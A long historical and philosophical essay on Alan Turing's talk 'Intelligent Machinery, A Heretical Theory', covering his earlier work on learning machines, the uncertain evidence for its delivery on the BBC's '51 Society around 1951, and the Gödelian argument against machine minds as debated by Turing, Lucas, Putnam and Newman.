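# Alan Turing's talk "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (c. 1951): its text, date and argument

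## Turing's work on machine intelligence before the talk

"Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" is a short talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Scholars usually date it to about 1951 and connect it with the '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. Turing questions the commonplace that nobody can make a machine think for them. He argues that a machine able to learn by experience could come to simulate the human mind closely, including its mistakes. A schoolmaster would educate it by typing remarks on a keyboard and pressing one of two keys to signal pleasure or pain. Assuming for the sake of argument that people succeed in building such machines, Turing thinks the machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Readers remember the talk mostly for this ending, which came from one of the founders of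 computing when programmers had managed only the most straightforward tasks.

### Turing and the Manchester computer

Turing turned 39 in June 1951. His reputation among mathematicians rested on a 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers", and the Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 1951 for this work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. He had spent the war at Bletchley Park, the government's codebreaking headquarters, where he broke the German navy's Enigma cipher and was the principal designer of the bombe, a high-speed codebreaking machine. This wartime work was still secret in 1951. In 1945 he joined the National Physical Laboratory in London to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE. Progress was slow, and Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, his edition of Turing's main papers, attributes this largely to bad management.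 In 1948 Turing left for Manchester University at the invitation of the mathematician Max Newman. The Computing Machine Laboratory there had no Director, and Turing became its Deputy Director as well as a Reader, a senior academic rank below professor.

Turing's later claims about machines depend on an idea in his 1936 paper. He imagined a device that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an endless paper tape. Its next move depends only on the symbol in front of it and on which of a fixed number of internal states it is in, and a table lists the moves. A four-line table is enough for a machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, with a blank square after each digit. Different tables make different machines, but because a table is a string of symbols, it can be written on another machine's tape. Turing showed how to design a single machine, called a universal machine, that reads any such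 table and does whatever the machine it describes would have done. Engineers who have a universal machine with enough memory can do a different calculation by writing new instructions instead of building another machine.

A stored-program computer is the electronic version of Turing's universal machine. It holds its instructions in memory, in the same digits as the numbers it works on. Some earlier machines, such as the wartime Colossus, took their instructions from plugs and switches that operators had to reset for each task. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the example instruction 6809430217. The final 17 stands for addition, and the other digits give two positions in memory. The computer adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result in position 4302. Since an instruction is a number, the computer can do arithmetic on it,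 and so can change its own program as it runs.

Engineers at Manchester ran the first working stored-program computer, a small prototype, on 21 June 1948. Turing designed the input mechanism and programming system for its larger successor and wrote the manual. In 1950 he gave the Manchester machine's storage as about 165,000 binary digits (roughly 20 kilobytes) and counted it among the slower modern machines. From 1951 he used the Ferranti Mark I, the first stored-program computer produced for sale, to model how living things grow. Computers in those years mostly did calculations that a mathematician had planned from start to finish. Turing conceded that a computer used in this way originates nothing.

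### From the 1947 lecture to the May 1951 broadcast

In his 1945 design for the ACE, Turing remarked that a machine might display intelligence if its makers accepted occasional serious mistakes. He returned to the subject in February 1947 in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which according to Copeland is the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Much of the lecture is about circuits and punched cards, but near the end Turing responds to the complaint that computers can only do what people instruct them to do. He imagines a machine whose initial instructions can sometimes modify themselves. After running for some time, it might hold instructions that bore no resemblance to the originals and still do useful calculations, perhaps the ones its makers wanted, but far more efficiently. The people who loaded the program would not have foreseen this. Turing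 compares the machine to a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and says we would then have to regard it as showing intelligence.

Turing's word "obliged" is strong, since a sceptic could accept his whole account and still credit the machine's improvement to whoever wrote its first instructions. Turing had to return to this objection in 1948 and again in 1951. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and letting it alter its own instructions provided a way to do this, but he admitted that this "does not get us very far".

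Turing ended the lecture with a plea for fair play toward machines. Gödel's theorem and related results show that a machine which never gives a wrong answer must leave some mathematical questions unanswered. Turing replied that human mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and nobody holds it against them. He concluded that a machine required to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems do not settle how much intelligence a fallible machine might show.

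Turing left for a sabbatical in Cambridge that autumn. Sir Charles Darwin, the Director of the National Physical Laboratory, wrote that Turing wanted to study, among other things, whether a machine could learn by experience. Turing delivered his findings in the summer of 1948 as a report, "Intelligent Machinery". Darwin dismissed it as a schoolboy's essay, and Turing never published it. Copeland calls it the first manifesto of artificial intelligence.

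In the report, Turing starts from the view that nobody should expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years of contact with other people. He suggests that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", a mass of similar parts with largely random connections, and that education organises it. His simplest model is a network of identical units. Each unit takes its two inputs from units picked at random, and at every tick of a central clock it outputs 0 if both inputs were 1 at the previous tick, and 1 otherwise.

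Turing used another design, the P-type machine, for his experiments in training. Its table of behaviour starts out full of gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it makes a random choice and enters it tentatively. A pain signal from the teacher erases all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing worked this through by hand, on paper, and reported that he had turned the machine into a universal machine after giving it an external memory. He admitted that the method was a little disappointing. He ran the machine for thousands of steps, at first under continuous pain, until he had reconstructed its whole table. He then decided what should go in the gaps and used pain and pleasure to force those entries in. This shows that a teacher who has worked out a machine's table can program it with two signals, but it falls short of teaching the machine as one would teach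 a child. In the talk, Turing would forbid the teacher any detailed knowledge of the machine's workings.

The public argument began on 9 June 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson, Professor of Neurosurgery at Manchester, attacked the idea of thinking machines in a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons. Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the intellect, and that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. A Benedictine monk then wrote to the newspaper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing, and the *British Medical Journal* supposed that he had not meant the remark too seriously (Gonçalves 2023, *Irony with a Point*). By 1951, Turing had reason to expect opposition from medicine and the Church, and to expect some readers to think he was joking.

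Turing published his fullest statement on machine intelligence in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. He called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with the "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden computer and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion binary digits of storage, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine, would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

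After answering a series of objections, Turing asks how anyone could write such a program. He produces about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He therefore proposes writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. Turing compares this to evolution but expects it to be faster, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can choose the next mutation.

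Programming a child's mind and then educating it saves work only if the child's mind is simple. Turing hoped it was, and compared it to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If a newborn brain contains a great deal of structure, the child program might be nearly as hard to write as the adult one. Turing also argued that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can get no more information than the number of signals the teacher sends. In his example, a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. The teacher therefore also needs another channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. Turing mentioned that he had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

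According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the BBC producer Archibald Clow met Turing in 1950, noticed a hesitation in his speech and advised against putting him on the air. Clow also suspected that a bad reception for the *Mind* paper had made Turing cautious. Christopher Holme, a senior colleague, disregarded the advice, and on 15 May 1951 the Third Programme, the BBC's most demanding network, broadcast Turing's lecture "Can Digital Computers Think?". Turing's mother recalled that he did not have the courage to listen until the repeat in July.

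In his May 1951 broadcast, Turing argued that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine if someone programs it to work out what that machine would do. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour could in principle be calculated, then a computer with enough storage and speed could imitate it. Turing acknowledged this assumption, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had disputed by arguing that quantum mechanics rules out any such calculation. The computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Nobody knew what program to write either, and Turing likened the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island without enough paper.

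He also returned to the complaint that machines only follow orders, this time as Ada Lovelace had put it. She had written a century earlier that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed that this described how people used computers in 1951. But he argued that one can give a machine orders without knowing what they will lead to, just as one can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. He said little about how to make a machine think, only that the method should be closely related to teaching.

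Before the talk, Turing had written little about how a machine would use what it was taught, apart from his P-type experiments. In the talk he goes into much more detail, describing a machine that keeps a chronological record of what has happened to it and builds "indexes of experiences", lookup tables that lead from features of a situation to the places in the record where they occurred. Whenever the machine has to make a choice, it looks up what it did in similar situations and how things turned out. Copeland finds this idea nowhere else in Turing's writings.

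Turing also goes further about the future in the talk than in his May 1951 broadcast. Gonçalves argues that the same argument about machines as rivals to human beings runs through Turing's statements in every year from 1947 to 1951. He is right about the theme, which appears even in the 1947 lecture, in a passage on machines taking over the jobs of the people who run them. In the broadcast, however, machines that think more intelligently than people are only a possibility, and Turing imagines people keeping them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In the talk he says that people should expect the machines to take control, and he does not mention turning off the power.

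## The '51 Society and the date of the talk

Scholars agree that Turing wrote the talk, but there is no firm evidence of when he gave it or whether he gave it on the radio. The usual account is that he gave it on the '51 Society. The programme's history is well documented, but the evidence for Turing's part in it is a line in an archive catalogue and a sentence by one editor.

### A debating club made for radio

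Staff of the BBC's North Region invented the '51 Society as a radio programme; despite its name, it was never a learned society. Coles and Smith (2006) reconstructed its history from BBC files in *The Fifty-One Society*. At a meeting of the region's talks staff in the Yorkshire village of Grassington, the producer Graham Miller suggested reviving the literary and debating societies founded in northern English towns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He wanted a permanent club that would meet regularly to hear a guest speaker and argue with him. Donald Stephenson, who ran the region, later claimed the idea as his own. Miller reported the programme's aims to a superior on 8 February 1951, so planning began at least eight months before the club first met.

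Miller and his colleagues tried to make the club look independent. It had agendas, minutes, a committee and elections, with a Liverpool professor as President and the vice-chancellors of Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester universities as vice-presidents. The organisers even tried broadcasting from the Grand Hotel in Manchester, but had to return to the BBC's premises because of technical problems. Members received a drink, a sandwich and modest expenses instead of a normal fee. The club was named after the year the programme began. The organisers hoped for 51 members but usually had 48 or 49. In 1952 the members included 22 academics, as well as trade unionists, industrialists, journalists, churchmen, an American sculptor and a former Lord Mayor of Manchester. Only about a dozen members came regularly.

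The club first met on 18 October 1951, and the BBC broadcast the first programme on 1 November. Each week a guest introduced a topic and the members debated it, with Norman Fisher, Manchester's Chief Education Officer, as chairman. The producer then edited the recording for broadcast, usually on the Home Service in the North. Miller compared the members to a jury, with a few expert witnesses in the room. He preferred questions of principle and opinion to questions of fact, so the question of whether a machine can think would have suited him.

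The first programme, with Lord Beveridge as guest, went badly. Miller later remembered the discussion as chaotic, and BBC researchers gave it an appreciation score of 56, against an average of 63 for talks and discussions on the northern Home Service. Later programmes matched or beat that average, and the audience rose quickly from about 100,000 to about 200,000. The Third Programme, which carried Turing's May 1951 broadcast, drew around 90,000 people to a typical programme in 1949 and apparently not many more in the next few years, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). If Turing did appear on the '51 Society, he may well have reached more people than he did in May.

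### What connects Turing with the programme

The plainest statement linking the talk to the '51 Society is in the catalogue of Turing's papers at King's College, Cambridge. In the entry for *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, archivists describe the talk as "a lecture given to '51 Society' at Manchester" and date it "c. 1951". The entry for another typescript has almost the same wording. It should not count as independent evidence, because that typescript was missing from the catalogues of 1977 and 1985, and whoever added it later may have copied the existing description. Neither entry gives a source for the attribution. Neither mentions the BBC, so a reader with only the catalogue would assume that Turing read a paper to a local club.

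Copeland goes further in his introduction to the talk in *The Essential Turing*, stating that Turing gave it on The '51 Society, a radio programme in which a panel discussed what the week's guest had said. He writes that the regular panellists included Max Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician in Newman's department who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. Copeland's footnotes mention that he interviewed Hilton in June 2001, and a reader could easily conclude from this that Hilton remembered Turing giving the talk.

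Copeland does not claim this. He cites the interview, given nearly fifty years after the event, for only one sentence, which says how the programme got its name, who produced it and where, and that it ran for several years. He gives no source for the sentence before it, which says Turing was on the programme. Hilton may have told him about Turing too, and is the obvious source for the names of the panel. Coles and Smith have since more or less confirmed the description of the programme from the BBC's files.

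Copeland seems to have changed his view of the talk between 1999 and 2004. He first published his edition of it in 1999, in a collection called "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing". Jones gives page references to two of the three texts, the May 1951 broadcast and the January 1952 discussion, a BBC radio debate among Turing, Newman, Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite on whether calculating machines can be said to think. The "lecture" must therefore be the talk, which Copeland was then distinguishing from Turing's radio broadcasts. In 2004, after speaking to Hilton, he described it as a radio presentation.

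Copeland probably knew from the catalogue that Turing had addressed the '51 Society, learned from Hilton that the '51 Society was a radio programme, and put the two together. That is a sensible inference, and he may have had other evidence that he did not mention. If he had none, his statement adds nothing to the catalogue's evidence on whether Turing was there. *The Essential Turing* prints the talk with permission from both the BBC and Turing's estate, which would make sense if the text was written for a BBC programme. But an editor who already thought the talk was a broadcast would have asked the BBC anyway.

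The text itself offers evidence both for and against its having been written for radio. It fills about four printed pages and would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read aloud, about right for a guest opening a debate. But Turing calls it "this paper" in its first lines, and he soon refers to Gödel's theorem and *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, without explaining either. This seems better suited to an educated audience in a room than to 200,000 northern listeners. However, Jones finds that Turing's lecture in May also demanded more of its listeners than the other speakers' lectures did, so perhaps he did not adjust much for radio.

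### The missing broadcast

No recording of the talk is known. We can infer very little from this, because no recording of Turing survives from any occasion, according to The Aperiodical's *I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts* (2018). The BBC recorded his May 1951 lecture on disc before transmitting it, but that disc is lost.

The lack of a known BBC transcript is slightly stronger evidence. BBC clerks typed out the May lecture from the recording, and their transcript is still in the BBC Written Archives at Caversham. Nobody has reported a similar transcript of the talk, and the known typescripts come from Turing's own papers.

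People who have counted Turing's broadcasts have generally found two. Jones is the most explicit. Five computer pioneers, including Turing, spoke in the BBC series of May and June 1951, and Jones writes that none of them took part in any further BBC broadcast about computers apart from the January 1952 discussion. This directly contradicts Copeland, although Jones does not discuss the talk. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones 2016) lists the BBC broadcasts from 1946 to 1956 on computers, brains and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) that Jones knows of and whose texts survive. The list includes Turing's broadcasts of 15 May 1951 and 14 January 1952, but no '51 Society broadcast by any speaker.

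Turing's mother, Sara Turing, gives the same two dates in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of a biography she first published in 1959. She calls the May lecture his first broadcast and goes straight on to the January 1952 discussion. Her account is not fully reliable, since she leaves the mathematician Douglas Hartree out of the May series and so counts her son's lecture as the second instead of the third. She could also easily have missed a programme that only northern listeners received.

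Jones's statement is the strongest evidence, and it would nearly settle the matter if he had searched the records of the '51 Society, but he probably had not. Coles and Smith report that nobody had consulted the BBC's files on the Society before them, and that the archive catalogued the files for their use. They presented an early version of their study in July 2004, and Jones's first article appeared in a journal issue dated April–June 2004. His later list includes only broadcasts with surviving texts. One of them is a talk from the BBC's West of England service, so he did not ignore the regions, but a guest's opening remarks in a weekly discussion programme are much easier to overlook than a lecture with its own title.

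The BBC's organisation would also have kept a '51 Society programme apart from Turing's other broadcasts. T. S. Gregory produced both the May 1951 series and the January 1952 discussion, and was responsible for most of the Third Programme's other broadcasts about computers, so anyone who follows his work will find both of Turing's appearances. A '51 Society programme would have had a different producer, on a different network, and its paperwork would have gone into the North Region's files.

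Coles and Smith did read those files, and they do not name Turing either. But they were writing about adult education and name only about thirty speakers, mostly politicians, historians, writers and broadcasters, to show the range of the programme. A *Radio Times* headline in March 1955 announced the Society's "century", with five of its nine seasons still to come. If the century refers to programmes, Coles and Smith left out most of the speakers. They also do not mention Newman, Polanyi or Hilton, whom Copeland describes as regulars. They count eight university members from the Manchester area in 1952 but do not name them. A membership list would show whether Copeland is right about the panel, and so how far to trust the rest of his account.

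A search can easily miss a broadcast, as happened with a better-documented programme. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin recorded a discussion for the Society on 18 March 1958, and the BBC transmitted it eight days later in a 45-minute slot. According to *National Superiority and Inferiority*, from Wolfson College, Oxford, the BBC Written Archives hold several transcripts from the series, but a search for Berlin's under the series name and three different titles found nothing. The text exists only because a tape survived and Henry Hardy transcribed it. Turing's programme could be missing from the archives in the same way, or it could be filed under a title that mentions neither heresy nor machinery.

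No *Radio Times* listing for the talk has come to light. A programme made for the North would probably be listed in the magazine's regional variations, but the BBC still had regional variations to add when it opened its online database of the magazine in 2014, according to The Next Web's *The BBC debuts Genome, a database covering all Radio Times listings* (2014). The magazine's northern edition for the winter of 1951–52 would be a much better place to look.

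### Dating the talk

If the catalogue is right that Turing wrote the talk for the '51 Society, he cannot have given it to the club before 18 October 1951, when the members first met, five months after the May 1951 broadcast. Beveridge took the programme of 1 November, which leaves at most eight weekly programmes for Turing before the end of the year. But "c. 1951" could easily cover the early months of 1952, and we cannot tell whether the talk came before or after the January 1952 discussion. The only firm latest date is Turing's death in June 1954.

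Readers of *The Essential Turing* could easily get the order wrong, because Copeland prints the talk immediately before the May 1951 broadcast. The order matters because the talk's ending goes further than anything Turing said in May. If the talk came second, his public prediction became much bolder within a few months, or perhaps he felt freer among people he knew. If it came first, he toned the prediction down for a national audience. The link with the '51 Society suggests that the talk came second, but this evidence is only as reliable as the link itself.

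The date of delivery is also weak evidence of when Turing wrote the text. Miller was planning the programme by February 1951 and could have approached Turing in the spring or summer. Turing could also have reused a paper he had written for something else. Much of the talk continues the discussion of machine learning in his *Mind* paper of October 1950, so an early draft would not be surprising. A text written in, say, March 1951 and read to the club in November would be consistent with the catalogue and still predate the May 1951 broadcast.

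It is harder to establish what happened on the day. The simplest possibility is that the talk was broadcast, because the club existed to make broadcasts. That would mean Jones and Sara Turing both missed the programme, and there are fairly good reasons why they might have.

Turing might instead have recorded a discussion that the BBC never used. This would explain why the catalogue has him lecturing to the Society while nobody lists a broadcast. Miller could have made trial recordings for a new format, or dropped a discussion that went as badly as Beveridge's. But this is a guess, and Coles and Smith do not mention any trial or abandoned recording.

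Taken literally, the catalogue's phrase "a lecture given to" suggests a talk that was not broadcast. But Coles and Smith describe no occasion on which the members gathered to hear a guest without making a recording. Many members travelled from Leeds or Liverpool to take part, and they seem unlikely to have made the journey for an unrecorded lecture. Turing could instead have addressed another Manchester group with a similar name, since the catalogue identifies the Society only by name, but there is no evidence of such a group.

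A northern broadcast in the winter of 1951–52 seems to me the most likely of these. Copeland states it as fact, but the evidence does not justify that.

### Files that could settle it

The first file to check at Caversham is R51/172, which might be enough to answer the question. Coles and Smith cite it for the minutes of the inaugural meeting and for the Secretary's report to the annual general meeting of 28 May 1952. That report came at the end of the Society's first season, and if it lists the season's programmes, it should show whether Turing was among the guests.

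File N8/56/1 contains the audience research report on the first programme, and N8/56/45 includes a 1958 memo about the choice of a speaker. If the files between them are in date order, the ones immediately after N8/56/1 should cover the programmes of late 1951 and early 1952.

Miller's papers could help explain the planning. N8/62/1 contains his report of February 1951 and his 1972 history of the Society, and N8/62/3 contains a note from April 1953. The memos that Coles and Smith cite from R51/828/1 date from 1955 to 1958, which is probably too late to be useful. Letters between the BBC and Turing would be more useful than any of these, because an invitation from Miller would show when Turing was asked to speak and might also give the proposed topic.

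If Turing's name is not in the records of the first season, the search would have to continue through the seasons up to 1954. A complete list of programmes without him would rule out a broadcast but not a discarded recording. The best evidence for such a recording would be the club's minutes.

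## Why a machine's limits do not show that it cannot think

Turing opens the talk by questioning a saying that he thinks most people accept without question: "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He begins with the reason people believe it. Most machines are built to do one specific job quickly and reliably, and very often they repeat the same series of operations. People who have seen only such machines naturally suppose that no machine can do anything else.

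Turing had explained the mistake at more length in 1950. He wrote that people see thousands of machines, notice that each is useless for any purpose slightly different from its own, and conclude that this must be true of all machines. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limitations to the very small storage of most machines. In the talk, Turing argues instead that a mathematical logician cannot accept the popular view, because logicians know of possible machines that would do "something very close to thinking". He does not mention storage at this point.

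### A machine that looks for proofs

Turing uses *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13) as his example. In it, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell wrote mathematical statements as formulas, strings of symbols from a fixed list. They assumed some formulas, called axioms, without proof and gave rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A formal proof is a list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A person or a machine can check such a proof without understanding the mathematics, by comparing each line with the axioms and rules.

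A machine that can check proofs can also look for them. Turing does not explain how, but the usual method is to write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and check whether each one is a valid proof. To decide a formula, the machine searches until it finds a proof of the formula or of its negation, then stops and reports that the formula is provable or disprovable. Every string has a place in the order, so the machine will eventually reach such a proof if one exists. If neither exists, it runs for ever.

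Turing says only that these machines are "theoretically possible", and the theory does not take running time into account. With an alphabet of twenty symbols there are about 10⁶⁵ strings of length fifty, which is very short for a proof. A machine that checked a billion of these strings every second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years to check them all.

Turing's example shows that a machine can do repetitive work and still answer difficult questions. The machine only writes the next string and checks it, so a defender of the saying could also object that it is as repetitive as a loom. But it would give correct verdicts on formulas its builder had never considered, and a mathematician would have to think hard to reach the same verdicts. Turing does not claim that the search itself is thinking.

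Turing admits that the search machine behaves unsatisfactorily when it runs for ever, but he does not think that mathematicians do much better. They had worked for hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, and nobody in 1951 knew whether they would ever finish. (Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.) The comparison is fair up to a point, but mathematicians can also give up, or show that a question has no answer within the system they are using, and the search machine can do neither.

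### Gödel's theorem and the Mathematical Objection

Turing therefore says that a subtler argument is needed against machines of this kind, and he gives one. One can use Gödel's theorem "or some similar argument" to show that any such machine will sometimes fail to give an answer where a mathematician could. Turing had called this the Mathematical Objection in 1950. Copeland traces a version of it to the logician Emil Post in 1921, ten years before Kurt Gödel published his theorem.

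Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems like that of *Principia Mathematica*. If a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and is strong enough for simple arithmetic, then there are truths of arithmetic that it cannot prove. Gödel showed this by constructing a formula that amounts to the claim "This formula has no proof in the system". If the system proved this formula, the formula would be false, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove it. The formula is therefore true, and the system cannot prove its negation either. The search machine would work on the formula for ever, while a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Adding the formula to the axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a Gödel formula of its own.

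Turing preferred a result from his own 1936 paper, which is directly about machines. Suppose a machine M answers questions of the form "Will this other machine ever answer 'Yes' to anything?" Using a description of M, an engineer can build a machine D that works out what M would reply about D and then does the opposite. If M replies that D will never answer "Yes", D answers "Yes". If M replies that D will answer "Yes" at some point, D answers "No" to everything. M is wrong in both cases. If M never replies, D waits for ever and answers nothing.

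So M must either be wrong about D or fail to answer. Suppose a mathematician knows that M never gives a wrong answer. He can conclude that M will not reply about D, and that D will therefore never answer "Yes". He has correctly answered a question that M cannot. According to the Mathematical Objection, people have this advantage over machines, but the mathematician has it only because he knows that M is reliable.

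### Mistakes as the price of new methods

Turing replies that the machine has an advantage over the mathematician in reliability. We can rely on what it does as long as it does not break down, whereas a mathematician makes a certain proportion of mistakes. Turing believes that this danger of mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power to sometimes find an entirely new method. His evidence is that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods.

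A machine can make the same exchange. M fails to answer the question about D only because it never says anything false. An engineer could instead have it search for an hour and then guess, much as Turing had proposed in his 1947 lecture. It would then answer every question, some of them wrongly, and nobody could use Gödel's theorem to show that it must leave some unanswered. The theorem therefore does not rule out an intelligent machine. Guessing does not make the machine intelligent, however, since tossing a coin would avoid the objection equally well.

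Turing gave a better example of an intelligent mistake in his 1948 report. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss was asked as a small boy to add up a series such as 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and immediately wrote down 483. He had noticed that the numbers go up in equal steps, which allows a short cut. Turing then imagined a class doing several sums of this kind, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 199, in which one term is 112 where the pattern requires 111. Gauss might use his short cut and answer 1887. The less intelligent children, who add the numbers one at a time, would be more likely to get the correct answer, 1888.

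A machine that always follows its instructions can still make mistakes. In 1950 Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", which are faults that make a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", which are false statements that a machine in perfect working order can produce. His example of the second kind is a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do, and is sometimes wrong. The machines he has in mind in the talk would make errors of conclusion.

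His claim that originality requires risking mistakes is less secure as he states it. A mathematician who finds a surprising proof within *Principia Mathematica* need not risk a mistake, because a machine can check every line. The search machine would eventually find proofs that nobody had thought of and would never accept an invalid one. The risk is harder to avoid when a mathematician goes beyond the system, for example by adding a new axiom. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the old system cannot guarantee that the enlarged one is consistent. In early set theory, mathematicians made assumptions that seemed obvious but led to contradictions. Turing's claim is therefore most plausible for methods that go beyond the system, which are the ones that matter for the Mathematical Objection.

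### How much Turing conceded

Turing concedes more to the mathematician in the talk than in his earlier writings. In 1947 he attributed to an imagined opponent the claim that a mathematician ought eventually to be able to decide any formula. In 1948 he reported, again as part of an objection, that human intelligence "seems" able to find ever more powerful methods. In 1950 he pointed out that people had merely stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of the machine's limits. In the talk, he says in his own voice that one can show that a mathematician would be able to answer where the machine fails.

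He may have granted the point to save time, since his reply does not depend on disputing it. But the idea that mathematicians can always find new methods had interested him for years. Copeland, in *The Mathematical Objection*, points to a passage in the 1936 paper about an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can compute. Turing wrote that, so far as anyone knew, any given number of its digits might be calculable, but that eventually an "essentially new method" would be needed to get more. In his 1938 doctoral thesis he wrote about the "intuition" by which a mathematician sees that an unprovable formula is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1945 he had given up the idea of uncomputable intuition and come to believe that computable processes could account for everything the mind does.

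The talk is compatible with the 1950 paper if we read the concession narrowly. For any particular machine, some mathematician may be able to answer a question that the machine cannot, but it does not follow that any one mathematician could do this for every machine. Turing made this point in 1950, when he called our success against a single machine a "petty triumph". He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might also be other machines cleverer again. Even the narrow concession goes too far, because the mathematician still has to know that the machine is reliable.

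### Lucas's game

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that beating one machine at a time was enough. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds cannot be explained as machines. Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he recalled writing the paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 article, the only work by Turing that the paper cites.

Lucas describes the argument as a game. His opponent, who believes that the mind is a machine, goes first and specifies a machine supposedly equivalent to a mind. Lucas then finds that machine's Gödel formula, which the machine cannot produce as true but Lucas can see is true. The opponent may improve the machine, but the improved version has its own Gödel formula, so Lucas wins again. He thinks that Turing's remark about petty triumphs misses the point, because the question is whether minds and machines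 are the same, and even a trivial difference shows that they are not.

This is a good answer to Turing's remark. If someone claims that Lucas is equivalent to a particular machine, the fact that another machine could answer the question does not support that claim. But Lucas also has to show that he can always answer the question that the given machine cannot.

C. H. Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, doubted that the game proves anything about minds in particular and called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that this is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude that Lucas has a different kind of mind from other people.

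Max Newman had raised another difficulty years before Lucas wrote, at a discussion in Manchester on 27 October 1949. According to rough notes of the meeting, which Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman told Michael Polanyi that a machine could generate Gödel's formulas because a definite rule generates them. Lucas considers this objection and replies that a machine that applies Gödel's procedure over and over is still a machine, and has a Gödel formula that its own procedure never reaches. He is right about this, so Newman's observation does not defeat the argument by itself. But Newman thought logic could not settle the matter. He believed the real issue was whether a machine could do anything radically new, which people would have to investigate by experiment. He found it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper.

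### Do people know that they are consistent?

Lucas's argument has a gap. Gödel's argument shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. The machine cannot prove its own consistency, so Lucas has an advantage over the machine only if he knows that it is consistent. If he is supposed to be that machine, he has to know that he himself is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with him in conversation before the 1961 paper appeared.

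Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas replies that our inconsistencies are mistakes, like the occasional malfunctions of a machine, and that we withdraw them when we notice them. A truly inconsistent system can prove any statement, but people are not willing to assert just any statement. He adds that we must assume our own consistency in order to think at all. This may be so, but it does not show that we are consistent.

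Lucas's distinction between making mistakes and being inconsistent is also his best argument against the reply Turing gives in the talk. He says "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to" Gödel's theorem. If we could list everything such a machine will accept after making all its corrections, the list would be a formal system with its own Gödel formula. If Lucas is right, Turing's machines do not escape the objection by making mistakes that they later correct.

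However, we may not be able to list a machine's axioms. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He claims that the Gödel procedure works on this machine too, as long as a rule can list the added axioms. But nobody can put a provisional axiom on the final list without knowing that it will never lead to a contradiction, and in general no rule can tell us this. So Rogers's machine may well escape the Gödel procedure. As Lucas says, though, it might adopt the negation of a Gödel formula and so accept something false about arithmetic without ever contradicting itself. He concludes that such a machine could not be a model of the human mind. Turing would surely have disagreed, since he expected mathematicians and machines alike to accept false things from time to time.

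Turing described a machine like this at the 1949 discussion. He said that when a machine reaches a contradiction, there is a mechanism for going back to look at what led to it. Geoffrey Jefferson objected that this counted against the machine, and asked whether human beings do this kind of thing. Turing replied that mathematicians do.

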